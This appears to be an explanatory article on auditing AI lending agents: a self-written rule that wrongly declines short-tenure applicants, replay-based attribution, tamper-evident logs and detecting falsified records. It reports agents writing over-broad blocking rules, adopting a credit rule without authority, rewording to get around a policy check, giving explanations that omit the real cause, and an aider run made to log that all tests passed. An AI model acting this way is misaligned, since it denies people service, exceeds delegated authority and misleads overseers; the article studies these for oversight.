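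*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) states the error in symbols. A lender wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that an applicant with features X would default. A model trained on observed outcomes estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability of default among applicants with those features whom somebody approved. The two can differ widely if loan officers noticed things that the application form doesn't record.

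Often, most of the decisions in a dataset have no recorded outcome. In the LendingClub records for 2012, *Hidden Tails* counts 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and 337,277 rejected applications. About 86 per cent of the applicants therefore have no repayment outcome.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering the problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. When the software would have declined someone whom a loan officer had approved, D'Amour could check whether the borrower had repaid. When the software would have approved someone whom the officer had declined, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check. The company could therefore easily test whether its software should be stricter, but not whether it should be more generous.

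### How L preserves its own evidence

Suppose that the true default rate for the lender's short-tenure applicants is 6 per cent. This is well below the cut-off of 10 per cent, so L is wrong by the lender's own standard. If defaults are independent, the number X among 20 such loans follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing 3 or more is:

```
P(X ≥ 3) = 1 − P(X = 0) − P(X = 1) − P(X = 2)
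         = 1 − 0.94^20 − 20 × 0.06 × 0.94^19 − 190 × 0.06^2 × 0.94^18
         ≈ 1 − 0.290 − 0.370 − 0.225
         ≈ 0.115
```

An acceptable group would therefore look at least this bad about 11.5 per cent of the time, assuming the agent examined only one group. If it searched ten separate groups of 20 loans, all with a true default rate of 6 per cent, the chance that at least one would show 3 or more defaults is 1 − 0.885^10, or about 70 per cent. An agent that searches its store for patterns is quite likely to find an L.

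More data would normally correct the mistake, but once L is in force, the agent declines these applicants, so no new outcomes arrive and the rate in the store stays at 15 per cent indefinitely. The 12,000 decisions since February add nothing to it. Only errors that lead to refusals are permanent, because the lender keeps getting new outcomes from the groups it lends to. If the first 20 borrowers had all repaid, the lender would have kept lending to the group, and the rate would have risen towards 6 per cent.

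Agents make this kind of mistake outside lending too, although the example here doesn't show how often. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how agents learn unfamiliar games, describes an agent that tried to fuse two gems, jade and opal, and got slag. It later wrote itself an instruction never to attempt any second- or third-tier fusion, including combinations it had not tried. Over five episodes, its score went from 46 to 81 and then stayed at 83.

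*SR-Fraud* reports a larger-scale replay in which about 5 per cent of payments were fraudulent. Without stored lessons, the agent blocked between 5.1 and 8.6 per cent of payments, depending on the model. When it could write free-text lessons from past outcomes each week, it blocked 14.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 32.2 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5 and 41.4 per cent with GPT-5.4. Tan and colleagues attribute the increase to overly broad lessons.

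Their own design accepts a blocking rule only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its precision, a cautious estimate, exceeds a threshold. This held blocking to between 4.6 and 6.4 per cent. The design does not fully solve the problem, because a rule in force blocks the payments that could show it to be wrong. Since the system removes a rule only when there is enough evidence against it, such a rule will tend to stay in force.

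### Random approvals

The most direct remedy is to lend to some of the people L excludes. If the lender approved 60 of them at random, it would expect 60 × 0.06 = 3.6 defaults. With the 3 defaults from the original 20 loans, that makes 6.6 expected defaults in 80 loans, a pooled rate of about 8 per cent, which is below the cut-off.

The pooled figure is still too high, because it includes the 20 loans whose bad luck prompted L. The 60 new loans alone would give an unbiased estimate, with an expected value of 6 per cent, but the sample is small. The pooled rate has only about a 71 per cent chance of falling below 10 per cent, and if 4 of the 60 new loans defaulted, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their default rate would run from about 2 to 16 per cent. Sixty approvals would probably remove the case for L, but they would not prove that the group is safe.

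The cost of the experiment depends on the true default rate. If it is 6 per cent, the lender's policy already favours making these loans, and they cost it nothing on average. If it is 15 per cent, the lender should expect 9 defaults where its policy would tolerate 6. Borrowers who default are also harmed, through debt collection and damaged credit records. Without the experiment, the harm falls on applicants who would have repaid. D'Amour notes that bad loans mainly hurt the lender, which can observe them, while wrongful refusals mainly hurt applicants and go unobserved. A lender that looks only at its own losses will therefore run too few random approvals.

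The decision record also needs to mark each approval individually and include the probability with which the agent selected that applicant. Otherwise, a later reader may mistake the approvals for ordinary decisions or treat them as representative of all applicants.

### Using other people's decisions

To avoid experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Their method, called contraction, starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. The algorithm removes those it rates riskiest until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The researchers then count how many of the remaining defendants failed to return to court and compare the result with the stricter judge's figure. If the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the comparison is fair even where judges saw things the data do not record.

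A lender with many loan officers could do something similar. The invented lender has one agent, which applies L to every applicant, so there is no lenient colleague whose approvals would show how these people repay. The method needs variation between decision-makers, and a single agent doesn't provide it. Even with several decision-makers, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) finds that the assumptions required to determine a model's error rate exactly are too strong.

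Researchers can instead settle for a range. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues on comparing software with the people currently deciding. With one group of loan officers and no other information, the width of the range is:

```
(1 + ℓ) × Pr(officer declines, software would approve)
```

Here ℓ is the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid, relative to the cost of lending to someone who defaults. One end of the range corresponds to all the disputed applicants defaulting, and the other to all of them repaying. A randomised trial of two lending policies narrows the range, because under each policy the lender can observe repayment by some applicants whom the other policy would refuse.

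### Estimates, outside data and appeals

Credit analysts have long used reject inference, which estimates the missing outcomes of rejected applicants from the known outcomes of accepted ones. It causes no additional defaults, but it often depends on assumptions that the lender cannot check. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyzes 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and saw 169 default. Its author helped publish a correction for the missing outcomes in 2013, but now concludes that the data cannot identify what the correction was meant to fix. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise a model's accuracy while its recall, the share of actual positives it finds, collapses.

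Tan and colleagues use a more modest version. Their agent scores payments from 1 to 5 and blocks those scored 4 or above, and they use the outcomes of payments scored 3 to estimate what would have happened to those scored 4. The lender could likewise look at the outcomes of borrowers with six to eight months in their job. These would help it estimate outcomes for applicants with five months, but would be much less useful for applicants who started last week.

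The outcome of a rejected option can sometimes be estimated from other data. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) uses later market prices to track trades that an automated trading system declined to make. These prices don't show exactly what the system would have earned, because its own trade might have moved them. The closest equivalent for a lender is a credit-bureau file showing whether a declined applicant borrowed elsewhere and repaid. However, that loan may have had a different size and interest rate, and there would be no such record for applicants whom every lender declined. This method also reduces applicants' privacy, because the lender keeps collecting data about people it refused to serve.

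Appeals can also produce outcomes. If the complaints office reverses D-11204 and the applicant repays her loan, the store gains its first evidence about short-tenure applicants since February. The reversal needs a separate record because it shows that a person disagreed with the agent, not that the applicant was a good risk. People who appeal are unlikely to be typical, as they may be more confident of repaying or have more time. Appeals also leave the work of producing evidence to people the lender may have wronged.

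## Tracing a decision back to the records that shaped it

In August, the complaints office at the invented lender has to work out why the agent declined the applicant on 14 July. The office needs to see everything the agent had in its context that morning, which is possible only if the harness saved it at the time. It also needs to know which of those items affected the decision, and the most direct way to find out is to rerun the decision with one of them removed.

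### What to save at the moment of decision

The copy of D-11204 shown earlier was abridged. A fuller version, also invented, might look like this:

```
id:             D-11204
type:           decision
time:           2026-07-14 10:42
actor:          loan-screening agent
inputs:         application A-11204 (4 months in current job)
retrieved:      1. lesson L, version 1
                2. decision D-10877 (decline; 3 months in current job)
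configuration:  model build 7; screening prompt 3; retrieval settings 5;
                admission policy 2; lesson-writing instructions 1
tool calls:     get_credit_report(A-11204), returned report C-11204
authority:      automated screening under the lender's credit policy,
                delegated by the head of lending
human approval: none
stated reason:  "Short employment history suggests unstable income."
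decision:       decline
```

The "retrieved" field lists the exact entries that the harness gave the agent, in order and with the lesson's version. The version is needed because someone could later reword L and keep its identifier. The tool call needs its arguments and result because the same request in August would return a newer credit report. The configuration line covers whatever could change the agent's behaviour while the data stayed the same. The record includes "Human approval: none" because a missing line would leave a reader unsure whether nobody approved the decline or the harness failed to record the approval.

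A copy of the store made in August cannot replace this record. By then the store holds several more weeks of decisions, so the same search for someone four months into a job might return different past cases. An append-only log would let the lender rebuild the store as it stood on 14 July and see which records were available to the agent. It would not show which ones the agent retrieved, because that also depended on that day's search software, which the lender may have updated since. Ding and colleagues point out that an auditor can only guess which record caused an action if the harness does not link the two when the agent acts.

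### Five questions for an auditor

Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, each tied to a question an auditor must be able to answer. The last column applies them to the loan.

| Dimension | Question | What the auditor needs for D-11204 |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The decline and the credit-report request, with arguments and result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any retries, blocked attempts or approvals before the decline |
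| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the agent complied? | Every field that the lender's rules refer to |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the agent back to whoever authorised it |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Protection against undetected changes |

A log can do well on one of these and fail another. If it lists every credit-report request but omits the results, it covers every action, but no one can use it to reconstruct what the agent learned. Nian and colleagues illustrate lifecycle coverage with an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewords the message and sends it after a person approves. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent tried to get around the check.

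Checking a record against a policy has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or the question is undecidable. Nian and colleagues state a condition for the third:

```
F = the set of fields that the policy refers to
S = the steps whose recorded fields could help decide the policy
If some field in F is missing from every step in S,
the policy is undecidable from the record.
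```

Suppose the lender's policy requires a credit officer to approve any new lending rule before the agent applies it. No lesson's entry, including L's, has a field for approval, so a reviewer cannot determine whether L or any other lesson complied. Logging more events without that field would not help. Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", but it is useful to whoever designs the record, who can check for each rule that the record includes the fields needed to verify compliance.

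The method works only for rules that software can check mechanically, such as a requirement that a credit officer approve L. It cannot determine whether 20 loans were enough evidence, because that is a matter of judgement.

Detailed logging need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a firewall that some of them built, which checks each tool call against policy before the call can go ahead and keeps a signed record of the call, its output and the policy decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than about 23 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. But Aegis only intercepts tool calls. If the lender's harness inserts L into the context directly, the harness would have to log that retrieval itself.

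Their other headline number, 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, is weaker evidence about auditing. It comes from a program that reads source code without running it, and 64 per cent of the findings are tool functions that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues argue that a project with such basic holes is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That is plausible, but the number of holes in a project doesn't determine whether it logs its actions. Raw counts from this kind of scan can also be misleading. When the group scanned another platform with a later version of the same tool, automated triage classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

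### What each stored entry should carry

D-11204 can point to L, but the pointer is of limited use if L's entry contains little information. Ding and colleagues propose eight fields for every item of persistent state, and L's entry is missing four of them.

| Field | Meaning | In L's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The remembered content | Decline applicants with under six months in current job |
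| Authority | What permits the entry to influence actions | Missing |
| Scope | The users, tasks and periods it may apply to | Missing |
| Mutability | Whether others may revise it, only supersede it, let it decay, or not change it | Missing |
| Provenance | Its sources and every transformation since | Outcome records of 20 loans |
| Recovery handle | Links to the decisions and effects it influenced | Missing |
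| Type | Evidence, preference, policy, skill or executable commitment | "Lesson", which could mean evidence or policy |
| Time | When the system wrote it | 2026-02-01 02:15 |

According to Ding and colleagues, most memory systems represent only the value explicitly, and a system that discards the other seven fields cannot recover them later. Unlike the other fields, the recovery handle grows over time. It would have been empty on 1 February, and the harness would have had to add a link each time the agent read L before deciding. The lender could get the same list by searching its decision records for L, provided they all have a "retrieved" field.

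In the survey, 88 of the 435 works touch on auditing. That share is probably higher than in agent research as a whole, because Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on governance, including rollback and deletion.

Even a complete provenance field can mislead. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested whether stored memories followed from the history available when an agent wrote them. A wider search of that history found support for nearly 60 per cent of the memories that seemed unsupported by their citations. After that search, 17 to 21 per cent of memories remained unsupported.

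L has the opposite problem, because its citation is accurate but omits history that weakens the case for L. If the agent looked through ten groups of borrowers before it found one with 3 defaults in 20, that search is part of the evidence for L, and a list of the 20 loans leaves it out. The provenance field should therefore also record which groups the agent examined and rejected.

### Who allowed it

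Agent logs rarely show who approved the rules that the agent was following. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose keeping technical changes and human decisions in one time-ordered trail. Software records events such as the start of a training run or a change to a prompt. People record approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control) and attestations (statements, for example, that an evaluation is complete). Each of these human entries includes who made the decision, the reason, what it applies to and any conditions.

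In their example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that underwriters later find unsuitable. Investigators filter the trail by the chatbot's identifier and the date to see which model and prompt were in use, who approved the rollout and whether anyone had waived a control. They still have to interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice, but they no longer have to piece together the basic facts from emails.

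The lender's trail, with invented entries, might contain:

```
2026-01-12  Approval              head of lending approves screening prompt 3
2026-01-14  ServingConfigChanged  screening prompt 3 goes live
2026-02-01  LessonAdmitted        lesson L takes effect; approval: none
```

Ojewale and colleagues' scheme has no event like the last one. Nian and colleagues object that it follows a model through training and deployment but leaves out what an agent does at run time. The gap matters here because L changed the lender's policy as much as a new prompt would have. It is easy to close because the scheme lets each sector add its own requirements. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk systems might need an approval before any deployment, and the lender could require one before any lesson takes effect. They have demonstrated the scheme with a small software library but have not tested whether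 it helps auditors reach better conclusions.

Approving a deployment also does not establish what the agent had authority to do once it was running. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that each record include the whole chain of delegation from a person down to the agent. Each link can pass on only part of its own authority, so the agent may do only what every link permits.

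Suppose the lender's credit committee lets the head of lending run automated screening but keeps the power to make new credit rules. The head of lending cannot pass on a power she does not have, so under the lender's own rules the agent could not adopt L. The authority line in D-11204 looks valid because the agent had permission to screen applications. A reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing L with the limits on each delegation. Tallam tested the core of the policy software, not a full system with a working agent.

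### Replaying the decision without L

Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail shows the order of events but not that one caused another. Likewise, D-11204 shows that L was in the agent's context, but the agent might have declined the applicant anyway because of something in her credit report.

A common shortcut is to have a language model read the log and name the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best model used this way on a 2025 benchmark identified the responsible step only about 14 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a model that only reads the log still cannot distinguish what caused the result from what happened alongside it.

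Shah's alternative is to restore the exact state from which the agent decided, change one thing, and let the agent decide again. For the loan, the tester would load the saved application, retrieved entries, credit report and prompt into model build 7, then remove L. Software stand-ins must replace the real tools and return the saved results, because otherwise each rerun could trigger another credit check or rejection letter.

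One rerun is not enough, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. In Shah's notation, the agent draws its action a from a distribution π(a | s), where s is the state in which it decides. Hosted models vary even at temperature 0, which is meant to make them always choose the most likely next word, because rounding errors depend on how the provider batches requests. So the tester runs each version many times and compares how often each action occurs.

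Suppose the lender runs four versions 20 times each, with these invented results:

| Stored entries in the context | Declines in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
| L and D-10877 | 19 |
| L only | 18 |
| D-10877 only | 6 |
| Neither | 2 |

Removing only L cuts the decline rate from 95 to 30 per cent, a difference of 65 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 36 to 81 points). L therefore very probably affected the decision, though 20 reruns give only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

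That comparison understates L's influence if L also led the agent to decline the earlier applicant in D-10877. Removing only L leaves that older decision in the context, where the agent can still copy it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish the direct effect, which this comparison measures, from the total effect. To measure the total effect, the tester has to go back to a point before the fault occurred or remove its consequences too. Removing both L and D-10877 lowers the decline rate to 10 per cent, a drop of 85 points.

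The lender can divide those 85 points between the two entries using the Shapley value, which averages how much an entry adds over every order in which the tester could put the entries back:

```
L:        ½ × [(90 − 10) + (95 − 30)] = 72.5 points
D-10877:  ½ × [(30 − 10) + (95 − 90)] = 12.5 points
```

Testing one entry at a time would have made D-10877 look almost irrelevant, because removing it while L was present changed the rate by only 5 points. Shah applies the same calculation to the steps of a run. In an artificial test where a failure required two steps to go wrong together, it correctly gave the two steps nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated the method only on artificial cases, where the true causes are known. The number of combinations doubles with every entry, so an agent that reads 20 entries would have to be tested on a sample of the combinations.

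### Mistakes to avoid when comparing reruns

Random variation can look like an effect. At the rates in the table, a run with both entries and a run without L would disagree 68 per cent of the time, but two runs of the same version would also disagree about 26 per cent of the time, averaged over the two versions. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the disagreement within versions from the disagreement between them, and counts an effect only if some disagreement remains.

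Using too few reruns can also hide a real effect. *DriftGuard* (2026), which looks for stored memories that have started to distort an agent's behaviour, runs each comparison three times and takes a majority vote. If the lender did this with L removed, at the true decline rate of 30 per cent, most of the three runs would still be declines about 22 per cent of the time, and L would seem harmless. A system that checks many memories while the agent is working may have to accept such errors to save time, but an investigation into one complaint has time for more reruns.

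*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a scoring rule that could attribute a failure to the wrong step. It tries several corrections to a step and counts the step as responsible if any one of them turns a failed run into a success. If the later steps vary at random, more attempts make it more likely that at least one will succeed by chance. With both entries still in the context, the lender's agent approves the applicant 5 per cent of the time, so ten edits that have no effect would produce at least one approval about 40 per cent of the time.

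Deleting L also shortens the context and moves D-10877 up to first place, and either change might affect the answer. The tester can control for this by replacing L with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. *DriftGuard* rewrites the suspect passage to remove the suspected influence and leave the rest of the task intact. This preserves more of the original context, but a language model does the rewriting, so someone should check its edits.

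Comparing decisions with and without L also doesn't show which aspect of L mattered. Xu and colleagues built five pairs of memory systems that made identical decisions in such a comparison. When the researchers changed only the order of the records, one system in each pair made the same decisions as before, while the other changed between 54 and 80 per cent of them. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, a current model, swapping the scores attached to past actions changed its choices, but moving intact records did not.

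The lender could run a similar test by changing L's "derived from" line to 0 defaults in 20 loans, provided the agent can see that line. If the agent still declined the applicant, it would be following L's instruction without weighing the evidence for it.

### Checking that the replay matches the original

All these comparisons assume that the restored state is the one the agent had in July. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption on 24 saved states from an agent benchmark, using a fixed script in place of a model so that nothing else would vary. The copies restored from each state always matched one another. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed at random 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20 per cent.

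The snapshots lacked one detail, the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every replay matched. The final result was the same throughout, so checking only final results would have missed the fault.

Agreement among reruns therefore doesn't prove that they reproduce the original. The lender should first replay a few hundred recent decisions unchanged and check that the results match the recorded ones about as often as random variation would allow. An exact match is often impossible with a hosted model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, none of four comparable calls gave the same output, whereas a model they ran themselves reproduced all 34. The sample is small, but other researchers have found the same kind of variation. The lender also has to finish its tests before the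 provider withdraws model build 7.

Even a careful replay estimates only how the agent tends to decide. The agent still declined the applicant in 2 of the 20 reruns without either entry, so it might have declined her on 14 July even without them. The result also applies only to her application, and counting the other decisions that L changed would take many more replays. Replay also cannot establish that L was a bad rule, even when it establishes that L caused a decline.

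The lender could have run much of this test before L took effect. *ConMem* (2026) selects which memories to keep by comparing an agent's responses with and without each memory in three situations: when the memory is relevant, when it is irrelevant, and when circumstances have changed so that applying it would be a mistake. A trial of L on old applications would have shown the lender in February that this one sentence was about to make its agent refuse nearly everyone new to a job, though it would not have revealed the true default rate.

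### Why the agent's own reason is weak evidence

D-11204 includes a reason, "Short employment history suggests unstable income", which sounds sensible and does not mention L. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text may not be an accurate account of what caused the decision.

Researchers usually test such accounts by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model reports using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason mentioned relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint changes the model's answer but its written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. L, as a sentence in the agent's context, could likewise change the outcome without appearing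 in the explanation.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning was 96 per cent as similar as when they gave the same answer twice. For most of the models, a reader could therefore have learned little from the explanation about why the answer changed. GPT-4o was an exception, as its reasoning changed with its answer.

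Other experiments suggest that written reasoning can determine what an agent does. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to keep track of which log files were locked before moving any. When the researchers gave one model the reasoning it would have written if a locked file had been unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. A second model did so in 41 of 104. In a variant of the test, when they kept the reasoning fixed and changed only the history, the action changed in at most two cases.

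These findings are compatible if models rely on written reasoning mainly when a task is too hard to do without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that support this, along with a 2026 finding that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. Keeping track of locks over many steps is hard, whereas applying L only requires comparing 4 months with 6. The agent has little need for written reasoning to apply L, so its explanation deserves less trust than that of an agent working through a long calculation.

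A model's explanation can also omit a key factor without being false, and the model can still appear faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of how faithfully reasoning models explain themselves, cites work that distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how far an observer can rely on the model's text to detect what matters.

The harness should save the stated reason anyway, labelled as the agent's statement. If the reason had mentioned L, the complaints office would have known where to look first. The office can also test the reason against the replays. In every replay, the applicant had been in her job for 4 months. If short employment had been enough for the agent to decline her, it would have kept declining her after the lender removed L and D-10877, but it declined her in only 2 of 20 reruns.

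## Checking whether a record is true and complete

The replays loaded the version of D-11204 that was in the store in August. If someone had edited the entry since July, or the harness had left L out of the "retrieved" field at the time, the complaints office would have tested a decision that never took place. The office therefore has to check that nobody has changed the log (integrity), that no event is missing (completeness) and that each entry was true when it was written. Cryptography can show whether the log has been changed. Checking that it is complete and was true to begin with usually requires a record of the same events kept by someone else.

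### Chaining entries with hashes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)
```

Here r_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry so far. An invented log with three entries might look like this, with the hashes (also invented) shortened to four characters:

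```
r_1  2026-01-14  screening prompt 3 goes live             h_1 = 7c1e
r_2  2026-02-01  lesson L takes effect; approval: none    h_2 = a93f
r_3  2026-07-14  decision D-11204: decline                h_3 = 51b2
```

Suppose that in August someone at the lender changes r_2 to "approval: head of lending". A checker who recomputes the chain from the start finds two mismatches.

| Entry | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
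|---|---|---|
| r_1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| r_2 (altered) | a93f | 04d8 |
| r_3 | 51b2 | e6c7 |

The forger can replace the stored a93f with 04d8, but the chain then breaks at r_3. If the forger also replaces 51b2 with e6c7, every hash matches again and the altered log is as consistent as the original. A computer can recompute the hashes for a chain of 12,000 entries in well under a second. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions and logs each decision in such a chain, has the same weakness. If a privileged user rewrites the whole table, the only way to detect it is to compare the table with a hash stored outside the system.

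### Keys and checkpoints

A digital signature makes forgery harder for outsiders. The harness signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But the lender holds the private key, so it can also sign a rewritten log.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, considered an intruder who takes over the logging machine and its current key. Their earlier paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes the method. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a separate, trusted machine. After each entry, it hashes the current key to get the next one and destroys the old one. An intruder who breaks in on 1 August finds only the current key and cannot use it to work out the keys from 14 July. The intruder can still delete old entries, but the trusted machine will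 detect the deletion when the two machines are next in contact.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an attacker controls the machine, it will write whatever the attacker wants. The method also assumes that the machine destroyed its old keys, but a lender planning to rewrite its own log could have kept copies.

A checkpoint also protects against tampering by the lender. It is a copy of the latest hash that the lender deposits with an outside party, such as a timestamping service or a public log. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a checkpoint can prove that a record existed in a particular form by a given time and has not changed since. If the lender had deposited a hash every evening, changing r_2 in August would contradict every checkpoint since 1 February. With weekly checkpoints, the lender could have rewritten up to a week of entries unnoticed. A first checkpoint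 deposited after the applicant complained would not prove what the record said in July.

### Proving one entry among 12,000

To check D-11204 against a checkpoint, the applicant would need the later part of the chain, including other people's entries or hashes of them. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d:

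```
root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )
```

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the lender supplies the entry and two hashes, d and H(a, b). The checker hashes the entry to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a, b), and compares the answer with the root in the checkpoint. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^13 is 8,192 and 2^14 is 16,384, a log of 12,000 entries needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes with the common hash function SHA-256. With a plain chain, a checker who had only the latest hash would have to work through about 6,000 entries on average.

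*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted Merkle trees to logs that keep growing. In a log of 80 million events, the prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an event was present, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The short proof also means that the applicant doesn't need to see other people's files. However, the lender should add a random value to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a neighbouring entry and test the guess against its hash.

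Crosby and Wallach's design has a second kind of proof, which shows that a later root contains everything an earlier root did. This proof is needed because a dishonest lender could keep two versions of the log and show one to the complaints office and the other to a regulator. Each version would pass if checked on its own. The two bodies can discover the fraud only if they compare roots and demand a proof that one extends the other. Crosby and Wallach write that "Tamper-evidence requires auditing", because a change to the log goes undetected unless someone examines it.

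### What a valid seal cannot reveal

Suppose that on 1 February the harness stored L but never logged that the lesson had taken effect. The next logged event would directly follow the January entries, and every hash, signature and checkpoint would be valid. Or suppose that on 14 July the harness wrote "retrieved: none" in D-11204, although L was in the agent's context. The chain would preserve the false entry unchanged.

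Developers of these tools often acknowledge that the tools do not guarantee a complete record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains, Merkle trees and blockchain checkpoints, lists completeness as a non-goal. Its guarantee covers only the events that reach the recorder.

Descriptions of logging tools can blur the difference between an entry that someone deleted and one that the harness never wrote. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logger whose hash chain cannot prove that the agent recorded everything. The article's remedy is an outside witness that regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. This would expose a lender that deleted a day's entries and resealed the log, but not a harness that skipped an event, because the skipped event was never counted.

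Sequence numbers can reveal missing events if a component separate from the harness assigns them. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for multi-agent systems in which separate witnesses sit at the points every action has to pass, such as model calls, tool calls and memory writes. Each witness numbers the events on its channel, so a missing event leaves a gap in the sequence. A harness that numbered its own entries could leave out an event without creating a gap. The design cannot number anything that reaches the outside world by a route without a witness.

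### What agent harnesses keep today

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log that only the framework writes, and one of these uses a checksum. The other thirteen keep no such log.

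A language model did the reading and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. People re-judged some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit covered only systems with public source code, so it leaves out Claude Code and any private system like the lender's.

The researchers then tested whether sealing a record ensures that the harness writes it truthfully. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, an open-source coding assistant, and made aider falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added an invented sentence reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

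Records can also be wrong when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a research coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records. Of the 365 unaltered records the researchers checked, 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of these came from SWE-agent, and nothing in them showed that anything was missing.

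### How well readers detect a false record

A careful reader might help when the seal cannot. Dai and colleagues tested three language models and a panel of human volunteers on records from fourteen short coding tasks. Each reader also had the output of a failing test from before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written. The readers had to name the fault the agent had worked on, and the models also had to quote their evidence and say what kind it was. In a separate test, readers judged whether someone had altered a record. The researchers copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or invented one item in each copy.

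| Reader | Named the fault (%) | Overrated its evidence by (points) | Altered copies flagged (%) | Clean originals flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91 | 18 | 49 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | 55 | 85 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81 | 46 | 49 | 20 |
| Human panel (majority) | 79 | Not measured | 37 | 10 |

The records were clearly useful, since no model named the fault in more than 17 per cent of runs when it had only the final code. The human figure of 79 per cent represents 11 of 14 tasks. For each task, five volunteers read one record each.

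The third column compares how often a model labelled its evidence as corroborated with how often it was. The researchers counted evidence as corroborated if it rested on something other than the agent's own words, a lenient standard because it includes tool output that the harness filed. Only 16 to 22 per cent of the models' quotations came from material that the harness had not written, and 4 to 15 per cent did not appear in any of the material. If the complaints office asked a model how well the evidence supported its account of D-11204, the answer would probably be too favourable.

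Gemini flagged the largest share of altered copies, but it also flagged two in five clean ones. The gap between its two rates is about the same as Claude's, so it flagged copies more readily but was no better at telling altered ones from clean ones. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side, so cruder forgeries would be easier to catch. The people on the human panel were acquaintances of the researchers, and professional auditors might do better.

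The wording of the question also mattered. In 14 aider runs with an invented sentence, Claude quoted that sentence as the agent's own report every time the researchers asked only what had happened. When they asked whether the record was a faithful account, it flagged all 14. Asking about faithfulness did not help with omissions. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones, and DeepSeek flagged more honest records than incomplete ones. Stronger models now exist and may notice more inconsistencies, but an omission that leaves a record consistent is hard for any reader to detect.

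### Comparing two accounts of the same run

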